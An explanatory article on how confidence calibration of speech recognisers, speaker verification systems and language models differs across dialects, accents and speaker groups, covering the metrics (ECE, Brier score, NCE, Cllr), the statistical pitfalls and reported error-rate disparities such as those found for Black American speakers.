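# Uneven calibration of speech and language models across dialects, accents and speaker groups

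## What does it mean to be calibrated for one group of speakers and not another?

Many speech and language systems attach to each output an estimate of how likely that output is to be right. This estimate is the system's *confidence*. It may be a number, such as the 0.97 that a speech recogniser (a program that turns speech into text) puts on a transcribed sentence, or it may be a phrase such as "almost certain". A system is *calibrated* when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the words to which a recogniser gives a confidence of 0.90, nine in ten should be the words that the speaker actually said. If fewer than nine in ten are right, the recogniser is *overconfident* at that level, and if more are right it is underconfident. As a formula, for every confidence value c,

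P(right | confidence = c) = c

where the left side is the probability that an output is right, given that the system attached confidence c to it.

This condition pools everyone who uses the system. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a philosophical paper on risk scores, sets beside it a stricter condition, calibration within groups, which requires the same equality separately for each group g:

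P(right | confidence = c, group = g) = c

A system that is calibrated within each of a set of groups that together include everyone is also calibrated overall, but a system can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, give an example from criminal justice. Suppose 100 released prisoners have a risk score of 0.8 and 80 of them reoffend. The score is calibrated for the 100 as a whole. But if 81 of them are men, and 80 of those men reoffend, then 0.8 is much too low for the men, about 99% of whom reoffend, and much too high for the other 19 people, none of whom do.

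A speaker group is a set of people whom a researcher classes together for a measurement, by dialect, accent, first language, age, gender or ethnicity. Accents differ only in pronunciation, while dialects also differ in grammar and vocabulary. For example, "He done did it" and "He did it", a pair given in Northern Arizona University's *Language vs Dialect*, differ in dialect whatever the speaker's accent. Speech engineers often ignore the distinction. *Accented Speech Recognition* (2021), a survey, treats the two words as interchangeable in its field because both stand for the main variation in sound between speakers. The distinction still matters because many language models work from typed text, which carries a dialect's grammar and vocabulary but little or nothing of an accent.

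### Counting a recogniser's errors

To find out how often a recogniser is right, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript that a human has made from the same audio. Suppose a speaker says "we are meeting at the old bridge tonight" and the recogniser outputs "we meeting at the gold bridge to night". Lining the two up gives four errors: one deleted word ("are"), two substitutions ("gold" for "old" and "night" for "tonight") and one insertion ("to"). The *word error rate*, or WER, is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the reference:

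WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here that is (2 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 50%. The figure can exceed 100% if a recogniser inserts enough words that nobody said.

A recogniser assigns confidence only to the words it outputs, so the missing "are" has no score. Calibration therefore needs the accuracy of the output words rather than WER, which also counts deletions. Here, five of the eight output words are right, or 62.5%. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, leave deletions out of their calibration experiments for this reason. So do Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, who set aside 7,489 deletions among 394,348 aligned word pairs. This means that even perfectly calibrated word scores give no direct warning of dropped words.

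### Where the confidence comes from

A modern recogniser builds its transcript from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. A word's confidence summarises the probabilities of its tokens. Jia and Van hamme take the mean. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, found that the minimum worked better for the recogniser Whisper. If a word has two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.70, its confidence is 0.84 using the mean and 0.70 using the minimum, even though the audio and transcript are the same.

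Nothing in this procedure makes the number match the share of words that are right. Both papers report that raw token probabilities tend to be too high, but they can also be too low. A recogniser chooses tokens by the score of the whole sentence, so it sometimes chooses a token that ranked only second at its own step. Jia and Van hamme point out that the probability of a token in rank r cannot exceed 1/r, so a second-ranked token gets at most 0.5, however often such tokens are right. The usual alternative is a second, smaller model that developers train on transcripts with known errors to predict whether each word is right.

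The user of a commercial speech service sees only the final confidence score. In the sample output in Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels*, the transcript "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge" has a confidence of 0.96748614. That score may be less reliable than its eight decimal places suggest, since Google Cloud tells developers that the corresponding score for single words is "not guaranteed to be accurate".

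Speaker verification systems judge whether two recordings come from the same person. Banks use them to admit customers, and forensic examiners use them to compare a suspect's voice with a recording of a crime. The output that carries the confidence is a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observed speech if one person produced both recordings, divided by its probability if two different people did. As *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cautions, this ratio does not directly express the probability that the known speaker is the one on the tape. That also depends on the odds before the comparison. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, combine the two in logarithms, which amounts to

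odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

If the odds beforehand were even, a likelihood ratio of 100 gives odds of 100 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If the suspect is one of 1,000 people equally likely to have made the call, the odds beforehand were 1 to 999, and the same ratio gives a probability of only about 9%. Calibration is therefore defined slightly differently for likelihood ratios than for probabilities. A ratio of 100 is calibrated if it occurs 100 times as often among pairs of recordings from the same speaker as among pairs from different speakers.

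There are two main ways to measure a language model's confidence. One is to read off the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which on a multiple-choice question can be just the probability of the chosen letter. The other is to ask the model to state its confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked for a number from 0 to 100, while the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

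The two methods can disagree about the same answer, and an answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the text that came before them. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt. A finding that a language model is overconfident for some group of speakers may therefore not hold when its confidence is measured another way.

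### Accuracy, calibration and ranking ability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy at each level of confidence. *Ranking ability* is how well confidence places right outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

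Each of these can fail while the other two hold up. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, describes a model that is right 30% of the time and attaches a confidence of 30% to every answer. It is calibrated, but its confidence gives no help at all in picking out the answers to believe. (Raise both figures to 95% and the model is accurate as well, with ranking the only thing at fault.)

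A model with the same 30% accuracy could instead vary its confidence. Out of 1,000 answers, it might assign a confidence of 0.9 to 250, of which 225 are right, and 0.1 to the other 750, of which 75 are right. It is still calibrated and still wrong 70% of the time, but its AUROC is about 0.86, and a person who acts only on the answers at 0.9 will be acting on a correct answer 90% of the time.

Calibration can fail even when a model's confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time and assign 0.99 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one. A user who accepts every answer scored above 0.95 would then accept all of the model's mistakes.

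Real systems can also do well on one of these measures and worse on another. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognisers on the same 90 English recordings. Deepgram's had a word error rate of 12%, against 6% for AssemblyAI's, but its confidence scores better separated right words from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78. In speaker verification, *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) found that ranking held up reasonably well across accents of English, while calibration became much worse for some accents that were rare in the training data.

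ConfidenceBench compares 15 language models with only one person. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and the human volunteer answered 70.5%. The model scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105 on a measure that penalises the squared distance between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. The volunteer got fewer answers right but nearly matched the model's score by judging better when to doubt an answer.

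### How a pooled check can pass while one group's scores are wrong

In an invented example, a recogniser gives each of 10,000 words a confidence of 0.90. Speakers from group A said 9,000 of these words, and speakers from group B said the other 1,000.

| | Words at confidence 0.90 | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 8,280 | 92% | −2 points |
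| Group B | 1,000 | 720 | 72% | +18 points |
| Both together | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 0 |

When a developer checks the words from both groups together, 90% are right, and the recogniser passes. But its confidence scores are 18 points too high for group B and 2 points too low for the other group. The *calibration gap*, the difference between the two groups in how far confidence is above or below accuracy, is 20 points.

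The pooled check misses this because it tests only a weighted average. Group A has nine times as many words as group B, so two points of underconfidence in A cancel 18 points of overconfidence in B. The smaller a group's share of the test data, the larger the error in that group that the pooled check can miss. If group B supplied only 5% of the words, one point of underconfidence in A would cancel 19 points of overconfidence in B.

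Calibration is separate from accuracy. If the recogniser in the example had assigned a confidence of 0.72 to those 1,000 words from group B, 280 of them would still be wrong. Group B would still get a poorer transcript, but the confidence would be calibrated. Two groups can also have the same word error rate and differ in calibration, if one group's errors occur mostly at high confidence and the other's mostly at low confidence. A gap in accuracy between two groups is a reason to check their calibration, but not a substitute for checking it.

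People use confidence scores to decide what to trust and what to check. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes speech systems as gatekeepers in healthcare, recruitment and criminal justice, where a wrong word or a wrong match can seriously harm someone. An editor who accepts every word scored at 0.90 without reading it will miss about one error in every 12 words from group A and more than one in every four from group B, though the score is the same for both. To adjust for this properly, the editor would need to know which group the speaker belongs to and how far off the scores are for that group, and transcripts don't normally include either.

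## How is calibration measured group by group?

The invented recogniser in the last section gave every word the same confidence. Real systems give a wide range of confidence scores, and speakers of two dialects usually differ in other ways, such as who recorded them, what they talked about and who transcribed them. An auditor has to make several choices before computing a calibration gap, and a poor choice can create a gap or hide one.

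### Choosing the unit and the groups

The auditor first decides what counts as one output. For a speech recogniser, it can be a word or a whole utterance (a stretch of speech, often about a sentence long). For a language model it is an answer, and for speaker verification it is a *trial*, the comparison of two recordings.

A recogniser can have calibrated word scores and still be badly overconfident about utterances, so a finding about words may not hold for utterances. Suppose each word of a ten-word utterance has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the utterance has about a 60% chance of containing no errors (0.95 to the tenth power). The chance is higher if errors cluster.

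One advantage of utterance scores is that they can take dropped words into account. Suppose some speakers say 100 words, and a recogniser drops 20 and outputs the other 80 at a confidence of 0.90, getting 72 right. Its word scores are perfectly calibrated, yet it has lost or garbled 28 of the 100 words. If it does this for only one dialect, an audit of word scores will show no calibration gap. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence* (2021) describes a model that also predicts dropped words, and compares the model's confidence in each utterance with 1 − WER, which is 0.72 in this example.

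Next, the auditor sorts speakers into groups. Researchers often have no record of a speaker's accent, so they start from a proxy. Estevez and Ferrer looked up speakers' nationalities on Wikipedia, then listened to those from non-English-speaking countries and dropped the ones who sounded close to native. They also dropped anyone who had grown up in more than one country. Some of the remaining groups had far fewer women than men, so Estevez and Ferrer kept only the men. This prevented gender differences from affecting the comparison of accents, but it left open whether the same accents cause the same problems for women.

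Coarse groups can hide miscalibration, just as a pooled check can. For instance, overconfidence for a dialect's older speakers can cancel underconfidence for its younger ones. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) found only a few studies of bias in speech recognition that look at such intersections. One reason is probably that the groups become too small. If 160 speakers are divided among four accents, two genders and three age bands, the average group has fewer than seven people. *Beyond Global Metrics* (Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that detects voice disorders, had almost 2,000 recordings and did not divide speakers by accent, yet three of its six groups had only between 16 and 44 healthy speakers.

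### When the recordings differ as well as the speakers

Groups in a speech collection may also differ in how they were recorded. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains interviews with African American speakers in several US towns and cities. Earlier tests on CORAAL found that recognisers did worst on speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, and one team attributed this to the speakers' heavier use of dialect features.

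Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, noticed that interviewers had used tape recorders in Princeville but digital recorders in most of the other places. They took 316 utterances by African American residents from a documentary film about Princeville that was shot with professional equipment. Whisper's word error rate was 56% on the Princeville tapes, 29% on the film, and between 25% and 27% on digital recordings from two places in Georgia.

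Much of the apparent effect of dialect may therefore have come from recording quality. The comparison is imperfect because people may speak more carefully in a documentary, and an editor has chosen what to keep. Princeville's language also differed. When Li and colleagues trained small models to predict CORAAL transcripts letter by letter, most of the models trained on other places did markedly worse on Princeville's transcripts. Dialect and recording quality changed together, so nobody can fully separate their effects using the CORAAL interviews alone.

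These are error rates, but noise can distort calibration comparisons in the same way. If noise lowers a recogniser's accuracy faster than its confidence, a group's dialect will seem to cause overconfidence that actually comes from noisy recordings. Estevez and Ferrer discarded very noisy recordings for this reason. Recording both groups on the same equipment would be safer still, though even the same equipment may affect them differently. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

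### Deciding which words are right

The auditor aligns each transcript with its reference and marks every output word 1 if it matches the reference word it is aligned with and 0 if it doesn't. A mistake in the reference can therefore cause a correct output word to be marked 0.

Human transcribers make mistakes, which can distort measured calibration. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers on two parts of one set of conversations, scored against transcripts made by other transcribers. Suppose a recogniser is perfectly calibrated at 0.90, but the reference transcript is wrong about 5% of the words the recogniser got right. An auditor will measure 85.5% accuracy and find 4.5 points of overconfidence that don't exist. If transcribers make more of these mistakes with one dialect, they will create a spurious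 calibration gap. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), a paper from Amazon, suggests that transcribers may make more mistakes with speakers whom recognisers also serve badly.

Transcribers who hear the same words can also disagree about what to write. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL. Linguistic researchers familiar with African American English had made one, and professional transcribers working for two companies had made the other three. Heuser and colleagues scored the transcripts against each other, treating one of each pair as a recogniser's output, and found word error rates between 10% and 20%. Most of the differences they could classify came from decisions about whether to write down filler words, false starts and repetitions.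 The next largest class was grammar, where one transcriber had kept a dialect form and another had written the standard one. One of the companies, Rev, tells its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which doesn't settle which form to write.

A reference transcript that "corrects" dialect grammar can make a recogniser seem more or less overconfident for speakers of that dialect than it is. Suppose a speaker says "she don't know" and the transcriber writes "she doesn't know". If the recogniser outputs "don't" with a confidence of 0.95, it is right, but the auditor counts a confident error, which exaggerates overconfidence. If it outputs "doesn't" with the same confidence, it has changed what the speaker said, but the auditor counts the word as correct and misses the overconfidence.

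A reference transcript is more likely to conceal a calibration gap when the recogniser was trained on transcripts made in the same style. Rev's recogniser, trained on the work of Rev's transcribers, agreed more closely with Rev's human transcripts than any other pairing of recogniser and human transcripts did. Heuser and colleagues conclude that a single reference may not be enough to judge a recogniser. An auditor with several references can compute the calibration gap against each and see whether it persists.

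Even a perfect reference transcript doesn't show how much an error matters. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that WER treats all types of error as equal. Word-level calibration has the same limitation, so a wrong "uh" at 0.95 confidence counts as much as a wrong drug name at the same confidence.

### Drawing the diagram and computing the measures

Once every output has been marked right or wrong, the auditor can draw a *reliability diagram* for each group. The auditor sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence and plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie along the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Bins of equal width are easy to read, but if most scores are close to 1, the lower bins may hold only a few outputs. Bins with equal numbers of outputs avoid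 this problem.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 words from one group, with three bins instead of the usual ten or fifteen. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the words in a bin have the same confidence.

| Confidence | Words | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% | +5 points |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 70% | +10 points |
| 0.50 | 100 | 60 | 60% | −10 points |
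| All words (average 0.86) | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | +5 points |

The simplest measure is the signed difference:

signed difference = average confidence − share right

In this example, the signed difference is 0.86 − 0.81 = +0.05. A positive value means overconfidence and a negative value means underconfidence. Subtracting one group's signed difference from another's gives the calibration gap. The weakness of this measure is that errors in opposite directions cancel. In the table, underconfidence at 0.50 offsets some of the overconfidence at higher confidence levels.

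*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, prevents this by ignoring the sign in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. For the group in the table it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. Because ECE has no direction, two groups can have the same ECE when a system is overconfident about one and underconfident about the other. Errors can still cancel inside a bin, too. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of ECE that squares the distances, that binning can only lower the true figure.

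The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each output's confidence c and its mark y, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the group in the table scores 0.1465. This is the sum of two parts. The first, 0.0055, measures calibration as the average squared difference between confidence and the share of outputs that are right. The second, 0.141, depends on how accurate the outputs are and how well the confidence scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. Miscalibration accounts for less than 4% of this group's Brier score, so an auditor who compared two groups by their Brier scores would mostly be comparing their accuracy.

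The Brier score penalises confidence that doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, which ECE can't do. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers to questions of varying difficulty, with half the answers correct. ECE was 0.00 when every answer was given a confidence of 0.5, and 0.01 when confidence was set by the difficulty of the question. The Brier score improved from 0.25 in the first case to 0.17 in the second.

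Speech researchers often use *normalised cross-entropy*, or NCE. Cross-entropy charges each right output −log c and each wrong output −log(1 − c). Using natural logarithms, a wrong word costs 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999, and at a confidence of exactly 1 the cost is infinite. (Under the Brier score it could never cost more than 1.) The formula in *Error Correction by Paying Attention to Both Acoustic and Confidence References* (2024) is

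NCE = (H(y) − H(y, c)) / H(y)

where H(y, c) is the average cost of the system's scores and H(y) is the average cost of giving every word the same confidence, equal to the share of words that are right. A value of 1 is perfect, zero is no better than the constant, and a negative value is worse than the constant. In the table H(y) is 0.4862 and H(y, c) is 0.4685, so NCE is only about 0.04. Since H(y) depends on accuracy, NCE holds each group to a different baseline.

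The name "normalised cross-entropy" also causes confusion, because *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) uses it for H(y, c) / H(y), which is 1 minus the speech researchers' figure. Lower is better on this version, and the same group scores about 0.96.

Cross-entropy can also be used to measure calibration alone. The auditor corrects the confidence scores, and the resulting fall in cross-entropy is the *calibration loss*. In the table, replacing 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 with the observed shares, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, lowers cross-entropy from 0.4685 to 0.4456, a calibration loss of 0.0229. An actual audit should learn the correction from one set of data and test it on another. A simple correction, such as a curve with two adjustable numbers, is also wise because Ferrer and Ramos caution that a very flexible one easily fits chance patterns in a small sample.

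For speaker verification the usual measure is *Cllr*, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio. With LR for the likelihood ratio,

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker trials + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker trials]

A system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and so never provides any evidence, has a Cllr of 1. A ratio of 100 receives a penalty of 0.014 if the two recordings come from the same person and 6.66 if they don't.

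Cllr splits in the same way as cross-entropy. The auditor applies the correction that lowers it most without changing the order of the scores. The remaining Cllr, called the minimum Cllr, measures how well the system tells speakers apart, and the amount removed is the calibration loss. Suppose a system makes every ratio ten times too large for one accent. The order of the trials within that accent stays the same, so the minimum Cllr doesn't change and the whole increase in Cllr is calibration loss. Estevez and Ferrer had few speakers in each group, so they allowed only corrections that shift and stretch the logarithm of the ratio. They also gave different-speaker trials a weight of 0.95 instead of one half, partly because a false match is the more serious mistake in forensic work. Cllr averages over every threshold a user might choose, so it may not reflect what happens at the one threshold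 a bank has set.

Ferrer and Ramos would compare systems by cross-entropy or a similar score, and use calibration loss only to decide whether a system needs recalibrating. This is persuasive for choosing between two systems, because a miscalibrated system that ranks its outputs well can be more useful than a calibrated one that ranks them badly. But someone auditing speaker groups wants to know whether a confidence of 0.90 means the same thing for two people. Cross-entropy alone can't show this, since a group with more errors will usually score worse even if the system's confidence is exactly right for that group. It seems better to report the signed difference and the calibration loss for each group, alongside accuracy and AUROC.

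### Why small groups look worse by chance

ECE has a further fault, and it matters most for minority groups. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, the share right in a bin will differ a little from the confidence by luck. ECE adds up these differences without their signs, so they can't cancel. In a bin of m words with a true accuracy of p, the average difference due to luck is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

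The next table shows the result for a perfectly calibrated recogniser with ten equally full bins, all with confidence near 0.9.

| Words from the group | Words per bin | Average ECE from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.07 |

An auditor with 10,000 words from one group and 100 from another should expect the groups' ECEs to differ by about 0.06 even if the recogniser is perfectly calibrated for both. The signed difference is noisier in a small sample, but it isn't biased, because random error is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

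In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect malignant skin lesions, using a collection with about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. The model ranked lesions about equally well for both groups, but ECE and similar measures showed worse calibration for dark skin. When the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the difference in calibration disappeared.

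That result alone could mean that the smaller sample was too noisy to show a real difference. So they also simulated a perfectly calibrated system. Its ECE was significantly higher on a tenth of the test data than on all of it, while its calibration loss hardly changed. This gap in ECE shrank as they made the simulated system more miscalibrated, so sample size distorts ECE comparisons most when a system is close to calibrated, such as after recalibration.

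*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating the bias that chance adds to ECE and subtracting it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) sets out the steps. The auditor treats the observed share of correct outputs in each bin as the centre of a bell curve, whose width depends on the number of outputs in the bin. The auditor then calculates what ECE would average if the shares varied along those curves. The estimated bias is this average minus the observed ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* describes the method as a heuristic.

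Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do without bins. They divide the outputs into five parts and use four of them to fit a curve that predicts the share right at each level of confidence. For every output in the fifth part they then compute

s × (y − c)

where s is +1 if the curve lies above the confidence c and −1 if it lies below. They repeat this for each part and average the results. If a system is overconfident and the curve has the right direction, these terms are positive on average. If the system is calibrated, the direction is only a guess and the terms average about zero. The same method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

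In tests where the true error was known, Berta and colleagues found that V-ECE and its variants overestimated it in 13% to 34% of cases. Most methods that fit and score on the same data did so in 69% to 98% of cases. V-ECE tends to underestimate the error, typically measuring 84% of it. A curve fitted to very few words will more often have the wrong direction, so V-ECE may well make a small group look better calibrated than it is. An auditor using V-ECE would still do well to compare samples of equal size.

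### Putting an interval on the gap

A calibration gap of five points between two groups might be due to chance differences in who took part. The auditor therefore needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in 95% of repeated studies. The interval should be for the gap itself, because separate intervals for the two groups can overlap even when the difference between them is clearly above zero.

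The usual method is the bootstrap: draw a new sample at random from the data, with replacement, compute the gap again, and repeat a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. What matters most is whether the auditor draws words or speakers. A recogniser that gets one of a speaker's vowels wrong will probably get it wrong throughout the recording, so a speaker's five-hundredth word adds much less information than the first word of somebody new. If each speaker contributes m words, and the correlation between words from the same speaker is ρ, then n words carry about as much information as

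n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent words. With 20 speakers, 500 words from each and a correlation of only 0.02, the 10,000 words are worth about 900. An auditor who resamples words treats all 10,000 as independent and gets an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. One who resamples speakers, keeping each speaker's words together, preserves the correlation.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how confidence intervals change when single utterances are resampled instead of whole blocks. They simulated two recognisers on 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30, much as a collection might have 30 utterances from each speaker. With a correlation of 0.4 within blocks, 95% intervals from resampling utterances contained the true difference in word error rate only 41% of the time, while intervals from resampling blocks contained it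 96% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.05, intervals from resampling utterances contained it only 78% of the time. On real recordings of meetings, resampling blocks more than doubled the standard error. Liu and Peng tested word error rates, not calibration, but the signed difference between confidence and accuracy depends on the same clustered errors, so the problem should carry over.

In speaker verification, a few speakers can produce a very large number of trials. Estevez and Ferrer had at least 30,000 different-speaker trials for each accent, all from only 17 to 19 men. In language model evaluations, the repeated element is often the question. Grimbly put the same questions to models in several languages and with the answer options in several orders, and therefore resampled questions. For collections without speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*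 (2022) describes a way to infer which utterances belong together.

Resampling estimates noise but not systematic error, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out, so if the ECE is biased, the interval is centered on the wrong value. Resampling also becomes unreliable with very few speakers. An auditor who checks 24 groups and reports the largest gap will find a large one by chance alone, unless the intervals account for the number of comparisons.

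### Comparing groups whose items differ in difficulty

Two groups may also bring a system different work. One may have longer recordings, rarer words or harder questions. In this invented example the system behaves in exactly the same way towards both groups:

| Items | Confidence | Share right | Difference | Share of group A's items | Share of group B's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 95% | −5 points | 80% | 20% |
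| Hard | 0.70 | 50% | +20 points | 20% | 80% |

The two kinds of error cancel for group A, so its signed difference is zero, while group B's is +15 points. People in group B do get confidence scores that are 15 points too high, but the gap is unrelated to how they speak and would disappear if both groups had the same items.

An auditor can adjust for this by matching the groups on accuracy. The system is right on 86% of group A's items and 59% of group B's. If the auditor discards easy items from group A until accuracy on the rest is also 59%, the two groups have the same mixture of easy and hard items and the gap disappears, which is the correct conclusion in this example.

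Now suppose that both groups have the same items, mostly easy ones, but group B's dialect makes the system fail on them as if they were hard. The overall figures are the same as before, and matching on accuracy again removes the gap. This time the conclusion is wrong, because the auditor has discarded the items on which the dialect made a difference and is comparing group B's ordinary items with group A's hardest ones.

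An auditor can tell these two situations apart by matching items on difficulty. The auditor rates each item's difficulty by an outside standard and compares the groups only among items with the same rating. Grimbly, for example, rated English questions by how often up to 5,226 other models had got them wrong. The gap is zero at each level of difficulty in the first situation but remains in the second.

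Even then, the auditor can't be sure of the cause. If the system is less accurate for group B at every level, its confidence may be responding badly to the dialect, or it may be behaving as it would on any item equally hard for it. The difficulty rating may also be wrong for one of the groups, since an item that is easy in one language or dialect may not be easy in another. The choice of method can reverse a result. In Grimbly's data, models had a higher ECE in African languages than on the full set of English questions, but a lower ECE than on the hardest English questions.

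Randomly discarding group A's right answers until the groups' accuracies match doesn't work for comparing calibration, because it lowers the share of right answers at every level of confidence and makes the system look overconfident about group A. It does work for comparing how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones, and random deletion leaves both distributions unchanged.

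In a speech audit, the auditor can ask speakers from both groups to read the same passage aloud. This keeps the words the same but removes the dialect's own grammar and vocabulary, leaving a test of accent. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and an adjusted one, and stating which items and difficulty rating the adjustment used. The raw gap matters whatever the adjustment shows, because people who rely on a system's confidence can't swap their recordings or questions for easier ones.

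## Are speech systems more overconfident for some accents and speaker groups?

There are many published results on how accuracy varies across accents and dialects, but very few on confidence. The accuracy results are still a useful starting point because they show which speakers get the most errors, and so where overconfidence would do the most harm.

### Error rates since 2020

The best-known study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested recognisers made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 interview snippets from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser made the fewest errors (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers)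 and Apple's made the most (45% and 23%), but both had nearly double the error rate for Black speakers.

Transcripts were close to useless far more often for Black speakers than for white speakers. Averaged over the five recognisers, 23% of the snippets from Black speakers had a word error rate above 50%, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. The average word error rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

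The Black speakers' interviews came from CORAAL, and 21 of the 73 speakers lived in Princeville, where Li and colleagues later noticed the use of tape recorders. Poor recordings may therefore explain part of the gap. Differences in wording probably don't, since the gap was just as large when Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases used by both Black and white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' own disclosures, lists this disparity as a harm that the five companies did not disclose before or after Koenecke and colleagues' study appeared.

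Later tests give a more mixed picture. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of 16 people from Washington State, all made to the same standard. Each person read a list of words in the frame "write ___ today", so everyone said the same things. The table gives the word error rates. (ChicanX speakers are Mexican American, and the Yakama are a Native American people.)

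| Recogniser | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's recogniser did equally well for African American and white speakers, and Amazon's came close. With only four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could move any of these figures by several points. The researchers ran the recognisers in 2022, so the results are also older than the paper.

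The gap can be larger in ordinary conversation. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on patients talking with nurses in home healthcare. Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

Speech recognisers also make more errors with people who speak English as a second language, and how many more depends on the speaker's first language. In the tests reported in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, the mean error rate over several recognisers was 0.7% for US English speakers and 14.3% for Vietnamese speakers. Hindi speakers had the lowest rate of any non-native group, about 11 points below the Vietnamese speakers. The recognisers differed most on the groups with the most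 errors, so the choice of product matters more to those speakers. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hickman and colleagues that found lower accuracy for second-language speakers in job interviews scored by software.

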